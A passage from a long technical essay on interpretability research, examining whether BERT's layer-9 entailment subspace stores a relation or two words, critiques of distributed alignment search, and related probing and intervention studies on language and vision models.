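| dog, animal | forward | pug, animal (forward); dog, animal (forward) | 2 of 2 |
| dog, pug | reverse | dog, pug (reverse); animal, pug (reverse) | 2 of 2 |
| animal, pug | reverse | dog, pug (reverse); animal, pug (reverse) | 2 of 2 |

The moved relation and the moved word predict the same label in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both disagreements involve "dog", the only word in the chain with a neighbor on each side. Adding "not" doesn't change the count because it reverses both predictions.

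In a chain of *n* words, the share of agreements is (2*n* − 1) / (3(*n* − 1)). This is 100 per cent for two words, 83 per cent for three and 78 per cent for four, and it approaches two thirds as the chain grows. If the swaps had used long chains evenly, a score of 0.97 would be strong evidence against a moved relation, because a moved relation could not have scored nearly that high.

MoNLI's pairs are much closer to the two-word case. In the 200 test examples from 2020, only "dog" has partners on both sides. It is the hypothesis word in 48 examples, with a kind of dog as the premise word in 44 and a broader word in four. Suppose we draw the base's premise word and the source's premise word independently from those 48. They are both narrower or both broader with probability (44/48)² + (4/48)², or about 0.85. For every other hypothesis word, the two predictions always agree. Over all 200 examples,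 that gives:

(152 × 1 + 48 × 0.85) / 200 ≈ 0.96

So a subspace that carried only the relation could score about 0.96 on those words, almost as high as BERT's half-subspace. The comparison is rough because the 2023 swaps did not use that set of examples. If Geiger and colleagues drew the new words from across WordNet, more of them would have had partners on both sides, and the moved relation would have failed more often.

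It is also possible that no swap in the experiment could distinguish a word representation from a relation feature. This would be the case if every source paired the new word with the base's own premise word, as six of the 12 combinations do. The description of the training data fits both arrangements equally well, so the share of informative swaps could be anything from zero to a fair fraction.

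The same problem may explain part of the contrast with the equality network, where the search for the first object scored about 0.51. The objects in that task are random vectors, and none is more likely than another to match its partner, so knowing whether an object matched its partner in the source doesn't help predict whether it matches a different object in the base. Moving the equality relation would therefore score about 0.5 in the search for an object, while moving the entailment relation might score above 0.9 in the search for a word. The scores could differ this much even if both networks stored only a relation.

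The contrast between 0.97 and 0.51 is weaker evidence of a difference between the networks than it looks, though this doesn't show that BERT stores only a relation.

### A degree of generality is enough

The generality reading fits the swaps even better than the single-relation reading. In all 12 combinations, moving only a degree of generality gives the same label as moving the word.

Even a perfect score on new swaps would not have shown whether the half encoded "dog" or only something like "fairly specific". Each new word is a hypernym or hyponym of the premise word, so the swapped pair is always related, and the relation depends only on which word is more general. This restriction excluded unrelated pairs, the only cases in which a word's subject matters. Longer chains or words with partners on both sides would not solve this problem.

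The two or three per cent of swaps that failed could help show whether BERT compares degrees of generality. If it does, it might confuse words that are close together, such as "dog" and "retriever", more often than words that are further apart, such as "animal" and "pug". Someone could check this without new training by using the WordNet distances in MoNLI's files. The result would be only weak evidence, because close pairs could also be harder for a network that compared whole words.

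### Scoring the cases that disagree

Averaging over all swaps obscures the results from the informative ones. A better test would score only the swaps on which the two readings predict different labels. No sentence in the table below contains "not".

| Base | Source | If the hypothesis word moves | If only its generality moves | If the relation moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, pug | pug, dog | no entailment | no entailment | entailment |
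| pug, animal | animal, dog | entailment | entailment | no entailment |
| pug, dog | car, vehicle | no entailment | entailment | entailment |

On swaps like the first two, a subspace that carried the word would score close to 1 and one that carried the relation would score close to 0, so even fifty swaps would be plenty to tell them apart. A search trained on ordinary swaps might find the relation subspace, because it gives the right answer on most of them. The training set should therefore include enough swaps like the first two to make the relation subspace score poorly.

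The third row tests whether the subspace holds the word itself or only its generality. BERT's fine-tuning on MoNLI included no unrelated pairs, so its answer for "pug, vehicle" might be wrong even without a swap. The fair comparison is with BERT's answer when it reads a sentence about a pug followed by the same sentence about a vehicle. If BERT finds no entailment there but finds entailment after the swap, the swap has failed to transfer some information about what the word refers to. If it finds entailment in both cases, BERT may be relying on generality from the start, and these pairs couldn't show whether the subspace holds more.

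### Can the search create the effect it finds?

A direction that DAS finds can produce the right labels for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen.

Suppose the source vector is (1, 0) and the base vector is (−1, 0). Later layers ignore the first number, which differs between the two inputs. Changing the second number would change the answer, but it is the same for both inputs. Swapping the whole vector leaves the second number at 0, so the answer stays the same. Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which it was for neither input, so the answer can change. The swap has turned a difference in the ignored number into a change along a "dormant" direction, the second number.

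Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. They applied DAS to the hidden units of the small network that follows attention in one layer, and found a direction that appeared to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this network contributed almost nothing to the task. They also showed that the same mechanism can make a model appear to store a fact where it does not.

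These cases might also be described as two subspaces that both carry the variable but normally cancel each other out, so that swapping one of them reveals real structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but thought it implausible that such cancelling pairs exist in nearly every layer where their argument predicts them. Wu and colleagues disputed their interpretation in a 2024 reply.

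Makelov and colleagues also argued that swaps are less prone to the illusion in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and updates, than in the hidden units they examined. Those units pass through a matrix with a much shorter output, so a large share of their directions can't affect anything later. For the same naming task, they found a direction in the residual stream that held up under further tests. The [CLS] vector is part of the residual stream, so their argument applies to it.

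Most dimensions of BERT's entailment subspace could be directions that later layers ignore. Those directions could contain leftover information about the words, which could make the split appear to work when it doesn't.

Suppose later layers use one number, the hypothesis word's generality minus the premise word's, and output "forward" if it is above zero. The subspace also contains a number they don't use, ten times the hypothesis word's generality. If "pug", "dog" and "animal" have generality 1, 2 and 3, the base "animal, pug" is (10, −2) and the source "pug, dog" is (20, 1), with the unused number first. Moving the source's hypothesis word into the base should produce "animal, dog", which is "reverse". Copying only the second number would give 1, so the output would wrongly be "forward".

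DAS could instead choose the direction (0.995, 0.0995), which lies almost entirely along the ignored number. The two vectors differ by (10, 3), so the swap changes the number that later layers read by:

0.0995 × (0.995 × 10 + 0.0995 × 3) ≈ 1.02

That number rises from −2 to −0.98, and the answer is "reverse", just as if a stored word had moved. Yet the later layers of this network use only the single number that compares the words. This result depends on that number being graded, because a record with just two values, "forward" and "reverse", would not contain enough about the premise word to produce it reliably.

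It is unknown whether anything like this happens in BERT. Researchers could test this by looking for the attention heads that write each word into the subspace and the parts of layers 10 to 12 that read the words from it. If later layers read the two words from separate directions, that would rule out the invented network as a description of BERT.

### The freedom of the map

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with nonlinear transformations and raised a broader objection. If researchers may use any transformation to line up a network with an algorithm, almost any network will match almost any algorithm. Roughly, this is because a flexible enough transformation can create the match itself by acting as a lookup table. It can give each internal state a coordinate that equals the algorithm's variable, and after the swap it can send the result to whichever state produces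 the required answer.

The standard reply is to limit the transformation. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) rely on this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, where they use DAS with a linear subspace. The reply also applies to BERT, because both searches there used rotations, which can't assign states one by one.

The limit does not fully remove the worry. Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes reaches an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that the map itself may have learned part of the task. This warning sign can't appear in Geiger and colleagues' BERT, because it already labels everything correctly and IIA can't exceed 100%. The missing random-network control would be most useful here, because it would measure how high an IIA a rotation of 768 numbers can reach in an untrained network.

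### Effects larger than the network's own

Minimising the DAS loss can also exaggerate a result. In published work, swapping a learned part of a vector often changes the output more than swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine this puzzle in *Whose Effect Is It?* and prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector pushes the output in the opposite direction.

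In their simplest example, the source and base differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 when either number rises by 1, so swapping the whole vector raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, and swapping only along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The halfway direction raises the output more than the full swap because it also changes the second number, which is the same in the source and base.

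The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, so it favours such directions. In a film-review task with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one direction trained this way moved the final answer three times as far as swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained DAS to match the network's own effect rather than maximise the effect. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, this change alone removed most of the excess. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS found effects at places where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect.

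Geiger and colleagues trained their rotations on BERT with cross-entropy, so the criticism applies in principle, but it applies less to their reported numbers because IIA counts only which label scores highest. If swapping the whole vector would already produce that label, pushing the output further makes no difference. The risk is swaps that change the label only because the learned part overshoots. One could find those by also swapping the whole [CLS] vector in layer 9, using a base and source that both contain "not" or both lack it, so that only the word relation should matter. The published baselines do not include this comparison.

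The natural way to test the split is to compare an intervention on half of the subspace with an edit to the text. The edit replaces the hypothesis word in the base example, and BERT then runs as usual. If that half of the subspace represents the word, intervening on it should change the scores for the two labels by about as much as the edit does. If the intervention changes the scores three times as much, it is doing something that replacing the word does not, even if it gets every label right.

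### Moving one thing and leaving the rest alone

RAVEL uses facts about cities to test whether a swap moved more than it was supposed to, which none of these checks shows. Suppose the base is about Paris, the source is about Tokyo, and the swap should move only the country. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. If the language changes to Japanese, the subspace carried information about the language as well as the country.

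A search trained only to change the country can also change the language. RAVEL therefore introduces a multi-task version of DAS, which looks for subspaces that satisfy several causal requirements together. According to Stanford HAI's profile of Jing Huang, one of RAVEL's creators, this method achieved the best results on the benchmark with the language model Llama2-7B.

Recent work with DAS also uses more baselines than the BERT experiment did. Steele and colleagues gave models items such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" and looked for a subspace that controls which colour the model gives. They compared it with random subspaces and counted only its improvement over a cruder swap. Then they tested the subspace on other kinds of context, such as beliefs and memories, where one that only fitted the training items should have failed. They still describe their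 separation of contexts as only partial by RAVEL's standard.

This doubt applies more strongly to BERT's split than the doubts about dormant directions or flexible maps, because the claim is that one word can be copied in while the other stays. RAVEL's approach also works here if both words are copied in, each from a different source. For example, the premise word could come from "dog, animal" and the hypothesis word from "Labrador, retriever". Both sources are "forward", but the new pair, "dog, retriever", is "reverse". If a half carried its source's relation, or both of its source's words, the result would be "forward", which is wrong.

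## Do other networks store relations separately from the things related?

BERT may represent two words separately and compare them late, but this could be peculiar to one small network fine-tuned on one dataset. Several studies from 2026 use similar tools to examine hypernyms and hyponyms in newer language models, but most don't test whether a relation is stored separately from its two words. Two experiments outside hyponymy, on images and on quantities, come closer to testing this.

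### Probing newer models for hypernyms

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026) tests Pythia-70M, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal", averaged each sentence's token vectors, and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the best layer for each relation. Guessing would score about 0.20.

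| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Hypernymy and hyponymy differ only in direction, so the researchers also reversed the two words and exchanged the labels. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernymy and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponymy. (These scores are higher than those in the table because this test left out synonyms and antonyms.)

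The vectors must therefore carry some information about order. If the words had no effect on each other's vectors, the average would be the same in both orders, and a probe that labelled a pair correctly would get its reversal wrong. But a network could supply the order by marking one word as first and the other as second, and the probe could then compare how general the two words are. Unrelated pairs made by recombining the words of related pairs, such as Levy and colleagues' "banana, animal", might have ruled this out. But the researchers drew the unrelated pairs at random, so the probe may have recognised some of them from single words.

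Next, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the models' vectors into 32,768 features. For each relation in Llama, they picked the 256 features with the largest weights in a probe. When the probe had to choose among the four relations, adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs raised the share it labelled as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Adding the hyponymy features raised the share labelled as hyponymy by 75 points. When the researchers removed the features from related pairs, 35 per cent of the hypernymy pairs and 41 per cent of the hyponymy pairs lost their correct label.

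The researchers concluded that hypernymy is easy to strengthen but hard to suppress, because Llama encodes it redundantly in many features. The evidence for this contrast depends on the measure. The shares of lost labels, 35 and 41 per cent, are fairly close, but the probe's margin over the strongest rival relation fell five times as far for hyponymy (0.94 standardised units against 0.18). The paper also leaves unclear which direction is harder to suppress, because it gives "dog, animal" as an example of hypernymy in one place and "animal, dog" in another.

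All these effects are on the probe, and the researchers did not test whether Llama's own output changed. They chose the features for their weight in the probe, so some effect on its score was expected. The effect did not have to be large, though, since the same procedure in GPT-2 raised the share of any relation by at most 9 points. The study is decent evidence that a newer model's vectors contain information about a pair's relation and its direction. It does not test whether that information is stored separately from the two words or whether the model uses it.

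### Changing the hypernym of one word

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) did test a model's output in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, applies RAVEL's approach to categories. In one of its two tasks, a language model completes a prompt with the hypernym of a given word. If the base is a kind of bird and the source is a kind of vehicle, then after a swap at the base word the model should output "vehicle" as the bird's hypernym but still complete a prompt about its habitat correctly.

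The task covers 1,113 words in 39 categories. Zhang and colleagues scored only prompts that the unaltered model had answered correctly. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Multi-task DAS trains the subspace to change the hypernym and preserve the other attributes.

| Method | Dimensions swapped | Layer | Hypernym changes | Other attributes stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
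| DAS | 2,048 | 13 | 0.636 | 0.308 |
| DAS | 1,024 | 22 | 0.509 | 0.483 |
| Multi-task DAS | 2,048 | 18 | 0.496 | 0.530 |
| Multi-task DAS | 512 in each of four layers | 22–25 | 0.537 | 0.593 |

Zhang and colleagues rank methods by the average of the two scores, which reaches 0.565 in the last row. This is only slightly above the average of about 0.5 that a swap with no effect would get by their definitions, since it would score about 0 for changing the hypernym and about 1 for preserving everything else. The separate scores are more informative, because they show that even swapping half of the vector changed the hypernym in less than two thirds of cases and disturbed the other attributes in most cases.

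The separation was better for some categories, such as flowers, trees and measuring instruments, than for broad ones such as food and materials. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model mixes a word's category with its other attributes or the search methods are too imprecise to separate them.

The swap in Qwen3-8B tests only one word, the one whose hypernym the model has to supply. The hypernym appears only in the answer, so the model never receives "sparrow" and "bird" together and has no pair whose relation it could store. The result is still relevant to BERT, because a network that stores two words and compares them later needs information about each word's category. In Qwen3-8B, that information affects the answer, but it can't be cleanly separated from the rest of what the model has stored about the word.

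### Attention heads for 19 relations

A network might also have separate components for each relation. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (October 2026) looked for attention heads that serve one relation and tested them on others. They used 19 relations in four families. The taxonomy family covers hyponymy in five subject areas, with pairs such as "sparrow, bird" and "hammer, tool".

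Zheng and Shi's task exploits language models' tendency to wrongly repeat an earlier answer. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 attention heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer over the earlier one. They measured this preference as the difference between the two answers' scores.

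Heads found for one relation increased the difference by 4.72 on that relation, by 3.16 on other relations in the same family and by 2.80 on relations in other families, so transfer was substantial even between unrelated relations. A search on a mixture of all 19 relations found a set of 80 heads. On average, this set shared about 33 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with about six expected by chance. Results were similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

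There was little sign of a core specific to hyponymy. Zheng and Shi also expressed the improvement as a fraction of the damage done by the earlier answer, so 1 means full recovery and higher values mean overshooting. On the taxonomy relations, heads from the mixture of all relations scored 1.531, while heads from a mixture of taxonomy relations alone scored 0.943.

But these heads probably do not store relations. Zheng and Shi selected them because removing them reduces copying from earlier text. On ordinary prompts without a misleading sentence, the right answer was among the model's top three in 84.1 per cent of cases after they removed the shared set, up from 82.9 per cent. If the model's knowledge of the relations had depended on those heads, that figure should have dropped.

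The results for the heads for single relations are less clear. Removing these heads lowered the figure to 78.5 per cent on average, and Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that help to complete it. Those heads could contribute to a relation, but they could equally carry information about the first word that the model uses to work out the second. As in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the second word of the pair is the model's answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model stores a relation or two words.

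### "Same" and "different" in images

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) gave vision transformers images containing both objects to be compared. Vision transformers have much the same design as BERT but take image patches instead of words. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours.

They trained the networks on two tasks. In the simpler one, an image contains two objects, and the network classifies whether they match in both shape and colour. In the other, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the correct output is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. The small equality network learned this rule too. A network can solve this second task by classifying each pair as "same" or "different" and then comparing the two results, so researchers can look for those intermediate results inside the network.

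Most of the analysis concerns CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million images. After further training, it scored 98.3 per cent on new images in the two-pair task. In its early layers, attention from an object goes mostly to other parts of the same object. Attention then shifts to the other object in the pair, peaking at layer 5, and then to the other pair.

Lepori and colleagues used DAS to find out what the network stores at each stage. In the early layers, shape and colour occupy separate subspaces, and swapping one object's colour can turn a mismatched pair into a match. From layer 5 on, these swaps did no better than chance.

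To look for the relation, the researchers trained linear probes to classify each pair as "same" or "different" from its vectors. Each probe supplies one direction for "same" and one for "different". They then added the direction for the opposite relation to a pair's vectors and checked whether the network's final answer changed as if that pair's relation had flipped. At layer 5, it reliably did. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation had little effect.

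This is better evidence for a stored relation than any available for BERT, because the added vector does not come from a source pair whose objects could have been carried over with it. The evidence is stronger when the vector turns a mismatch into a match than when it turns a match into a mismatch. A fixed vector might make two matching objects look different by changing one more than the other. It is harder to explain in this way how a vector makes mismatched objects match, because the change that would make a red square match a blue circle would not also make a green star match a yellow triangle.

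The comparison is only partly independent of the objects. In the simpler task, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with vectors that no real object had produced. The network compared the objects most accurately when each replacement was the sum of two real objects' vectors. It was less accurate with points between two real vectors and failed with random ones. So it had not just memorised particular objects, but it could not compare arbitrary vectors.

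DINOv2, pre-trained on 142 million images, gave similar results, including directions for "same" and "different" that flipped the answer. The other pre-trained networks did not, although one of them, MAE, scored 93.4 per cent on the two-pair task. A network can evidently get most of these comparisons right without storing a relation that this method can find.

### Differences between quantities

Comparing two measurements is closer to comparing the generality of two words, because the answer depends on which of two amounts is larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the two numbers, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the sizes of their units in metres. The first length is larger when this sum is above zero:

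(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is about 1.96 and the second is −2. The sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Each way of splitting the formula gives a different hypothesis about what the model stores. Sasaki and colleagues tested four of these hypotheses with DAS, using about 1,024 dimensions in total each time.

| Hypothesis | Stored variables | Dimensions for each |
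|---|---|---|
| Differences | difference between the numbers; difference between the units | 512 |
| Identity | each number; each unit | 256 |
| Mixed | difference between the numbers; each unit | 341 |
| Common scale | each length, converted to the same unit | 512 |

The identity hypothesis corresponds to the word-pair reading of BERT, because it says that the network stores the items and compares them later. The differences hypothesis corresponds to a stored relation, though a graded one. Each variable came from its own source. Sasaki and colleagues trained on 20,000 swaps and tested on 1,000 new ones. Half of the test swaps should change the answer, so swaps with no effect would score 0.5.

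In Qwen3-4B-Base, the swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit. At that token, the differences hypothesis had the highest IIA at every layer reported, though the other three hypotheses also scored above chance. The ranking was the same with other subspace sizes, in repeated runs, and in other models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

This apparent contrast with BERT comes from a comparison that favours the differences. As with BERT's entailment subspace, a subspace that held both numbers but not their difference would still pass the test, because later layers could compute the source's difference from them. The identity hypothesis has more ways to fail, because it needs four subspaces that can each take a value from a different source without disturbing the rest.

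A second search inside the number-difference subspace, like the one done in BERT, would be more decisive. If intervening on half of that subspace could change one number without changing the other, the subspace would be storing the two numbers rather than their difference.

The models' errors are separate evidence that differences matter. Sasaki and colleagues used various summaries of the question to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer. Two facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82 per cent of the variation, while the correct sum explained 69 per cent. For lengths that were nearly equal, the figures were 76 and 2 per cent. The model apparently relies on two rough comparisons and errs when they conflict. It is therefore unlikely to answer by converting the lengths exactly to a common unit, but the results don't show whether it stores the comparisons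 or computes them late from stored numbers.

### What could explain the different results

Four of these experiments use interventions to look for a relation between two things that are both in the input. These four differ from each other in several ways at once.

| Network | How the task uses the relation | Pre-training | Place tested | Best-supported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | reverses it if "not" is present | text | [CLS] vector, layer 9 | two items |
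| Small equality network | compares it with another relation | none | first layer | one relation |
| CLIP | compares it with another relation | 400 million images | objects' vectors, layer 5 | one relation |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | combines it with a second comparison | text | last token of the second unit | differences, possibly with both items |

One explanation is that a network stores a relation separately when it has to compare that relation with another. Judging each pair first is a convenient way to solve the two-pair task, while BERT can handle "not" by comparing its two words in the opposite order. The results in the table fit this explanation, but nobody has isolated the effect of having to compare relations. Lepori and colleagues trained the same networks with one pair and with two, but with one pair the relation is also the final answer, so a direction for "same" could not be distinguished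 from the output. MAE is evidence against a strong version of the explanation, because it did well on the two-pair task but no usable direction was found.

The kind of relation could also matter. BERT may keep the words separate for longer because comparing them requires knowledge of those particular words, while testing equality or subtracting quantities does not. One way to test this conjecture would be to train two copies of a network on the same objects and the same two-pair layout. One copy would learn whether the objects in each pair are equal, and the other would learn an arbitrary list of which objects go together. If only the second copy kept the objects separate, the need for memorised knowledge would be the likely cause.

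Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pre-training data explains why CLIP and DINOv2 developed clear stages. The two networks trained on the most images showed the stages most clearly, and the two trained on the fewest, 1.28 million each, did not show them. But the networks also differed in how they were trained, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

Lepori and colleagues tested a related explanation. A vision transformer without pre-training scored 50.1 per cent on the two-pair task, which is chance level. They then changed its training to reward separate records of shape and colour, attention that moves in stages from single objects to pairs, or both. The first reward alone raised the score to 54.4 per cent, the second alone left it at 50.1, and the two together raised it to 94.1. Both properties therefore help a network learn to compare relations,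 but these results do not show whether large amounts of data produce those properties.

The effect of the layer has the most direct support. In CLIP, swaps of shape and colour worked in the early layers and failed from layer 5 on, while the directions for "same" and "different" worked at layer 5. Researchers who tested only one layer could therefore have concluded that CLIP stores objects if they chose layer 3, or relations if they chose layer 5. The "same" and "different" directions also stopped working in deeper layers, although probes could still read the relation there. By then, attention from the objects had moved mostly to the background of the image, so the network may have been using a copy of the relation stored elsewhere.

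BERT could go through the same change after layer 9, the only layer at which Geiger and colleagues split the entailment subspace.

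## When has a network learned the concept of a relation?

The statement that BERT has learned lexical entailment can mean at least four things:

- A probe can read the relation from BERT's vectors.
- BERT uses the information that the probe reads.
- Some state inside BERT holds the relation without the two words.
- BERT applies the relation correctly to new words.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria that cover part of this list. A network's vectors represent a property of the input only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and the vectors can misrepresent the property. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. They don't determine what else the same vectors contain, and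 the readings of BERT differ on this point.

### What evidence each claim needs

To show that the relation can be read, a probe must succeed on new words and reject false pairs made from words in true pairs. The MoNLI probes did neither, but they showed that a probe can identify the direction of entailment between two words already known to be related.

Even a better probe would establish little on its own. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made when its block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might succeed, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

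A probe can also succeed by using what the words alone reveal. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for measuring what a vector adds to a baseline. For BERT, the method could measure how much the [CLS] vector adds to the vectors of the two words. The words determine the relation, so the [CLS] vector can't add information about it in the strict mathematical sense. But a linear probe can't work out the relation between arbitrary words, so the [CLS] vector may still present that information in a form that such a probe can use. If the [CLS] vector helped the probe reject recombined pairs such as "pug, tree", BERT would already have compared the words.

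Showing that BERT uses the information requires an intervention with a predicted effect. Millière and Buckner add that the effect should be one that not just any unusual vector would cause. They describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses relative clauses when it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers altered a vector so that it encoded a word as either inside or outside a relative clause. If BERT uses this information, one change should produce more errors and the other fewer, a pattern that general damage to the vector would be unlikely to cause.

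BERT passes a similar test on MoNLI, since swapping the entailment subspace in layer 9 changed the label as predicted every time. This is the best supported of the four claims, as long as "the information" means anything that determines the relation, including the two words.

Showing that a state holds the relation without the words requires more evidence. Replacing the state with one from a different word pair that has the same relation should not change the model's output, even in tasks where the particular words matter. A search for the words inside the state should also fail, using a method that could have found them if they were there. In layer 9, the search for a word succeeded. Because of how MoNLI is structured, this result is weaker evidence for a stored word than it looks, but it doesn't support a stored relation either.

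Researchers can test whether a network applies a relation correctly to new words without looking inside the network. BERT did well on negated examples with held-out words, but those words had appeared in its pre-training data, so the result supports only the claim that BERT can apply "not" to familiar words in new combinations. MoNLI doesn't test whether BERT can tell related words from unrelated ones.

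A good score on new words is also weak evidence of how the network stores the relation. Even a network that stores only "forward" or "reverse" can fail on a new word, because an earlier layer has to work out the relation first.

### Learning from mistakes

Harding's third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, matters because people often want to explain a network's errors. In her example, a BERT model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT can represent a noun as a verb.

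Errors could also help distinguish the two readings. Suppose BERT wrongly predicts that "whippet" does not entail "dog". If it stores the relation, the stored value should be wrong, and correcting that value should correct the prediction. If it stores the two words, the error could be in the representation of "whippet" or in the later comparison. A faulty representation should also cause other mistakes about whippets, which a faulty comparison need not do. The BERT model in the 2023 experiment made no errors on MoNLI, so this test would need harder examples.

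*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for deciding whether a model has beliefs. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general.

For BERT, it seems useful to limit the claim to a particular task. The experiments show that a subspace plays the role of lexical entailment when BERT labels MoNLI examples. We would normally expect a concept to be usable in other tasks too. Someone with the concept of a kind can use it to answer "Is a pug a dog?", to sort pictures and to notice that a list mixes breeds with species. No experiment has tested whether BERT's subspace affects a second task.

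### Did the 2023 conclusion overturn the 2020 one?

In 2020 Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory" of lexical entailment and negation. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues wrote that what had appeared to be a representation of lexical entailment was "in fact" a data structure holding two words, which sounds like a retraction of the 2020 conclusion. Geiger and Potts worked on both papers.

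But the 2020 claim was about an algorithm. It used the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. BERT was supposed to embed the theory INFER, which is a sequence of steps. The 2023 experiment gave stronger support to those steps than the 2020 experiment, in which the swaps all agreed with INFER only on small subsets of MoNLI.

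A network can follow INFER perfectly and still store two word representations rather than one feature for the relation. The definition of causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) allows this. It matches each variable of the algorithm to a group of the network's parts, with a rule that translates the state of those parts into a value of the variable.

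Suppose the network stores a premise word *p* and a hypothesis word *h*. We can group the two and translate them with the rule:

*lexrel* = the relation between *p* and *h*

Storing "pug" and "dog" then counts as setting *lexrel* to "forward", as does storing "elm" and "tree". If the label depends on the words only through their relation, replacing both words has exactly the effect that INFER predicts. This rule gives no value to a pair like "pug" and "tree", but the definition allows a rule to leave some states untranslated.

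The 2025 paper treats the hand-built equality network the same way, taking two hidden numbers together to represent whether the first two objects are equal.

INFER therefore still correctly describes a BERT that stores words, but it has no operation that replaces one word and keeps the other. The second search in 2023 tested that operation. On this account, the 2023 result describes the same kind of process in more detail.

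If the split is right, it counts against one argument in the 2020 paper, that a network which handles "not" with new words must have abstracted away from the words' identity. BERT would then have handled "not" with new words without having abstracted away from their identity by layer 9. This comparison is indirect, because the two papers examined different fine-tuned BERTs and different vectors.

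The biggest change between the papers may be in the standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues contrasted BERT with the equality network, which they said "truly implements" a symbolic algorithm because its equality relation didn't split into objects. By the 2025 definition, BERT would implement INFER whether or not its relation splits.

### The case for a stored state

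On one view, a network has the concept of a relation only if it contains a state that represents the relation regardless of which things are related. If layer 9 of BERT represents only the two words, then on this view BERT lacks the concept of entailment at that layer, however well it scores on entailment tests.

The main argument for this view is that the network can reuse such a state. Once it has stored "forward", later layers can reverse it, compare it with another relation or combine it with other information, without using any information about pugs. A network that has only the words must repeat the comparison, or have it built into each step that depends on it. To judge whether "pug, dog" and "elm, tree" have the same relation, it has to process four words at once, while a network that has stored both relations only has to compare two values.

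The view also distinguishes having a concept from giving the right answers. A table of memorised pairs gives the right answer for every pair it contains, but few people would say it has a concept of entailment. Because the view requires a separate state, which is a condition on how the system works, it rules out the table. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a related slogan from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "no computation without representation".

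### The case for an operation

On the other view, a concept can be something that a network does. A program that sorts names alphabetically handles alphabetical order without having to store which name comes first in every pair. It compares two names when it needs to, so it can also sort names it has never been given before. If BERT stores two words and reliably computes which entails which, there seems to be no good reason to deny it the concept just because the result appears late or only briefly.

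According to Millière and Buckner, researchers usually explain networks by looking for features, which are properties that a network represents, and circuits, which are chains of operations that turn some features into others. Explaining BERT's labels requires both. On the word-pair reading, the words are the features and the circuit computes entailment from them.

The 2025 paper extends this idea with two circuits for the equality task. The first checks whether each pair of objects matches and then compares the two results. The second computes the answer from all four objects in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but no later step uses that record.

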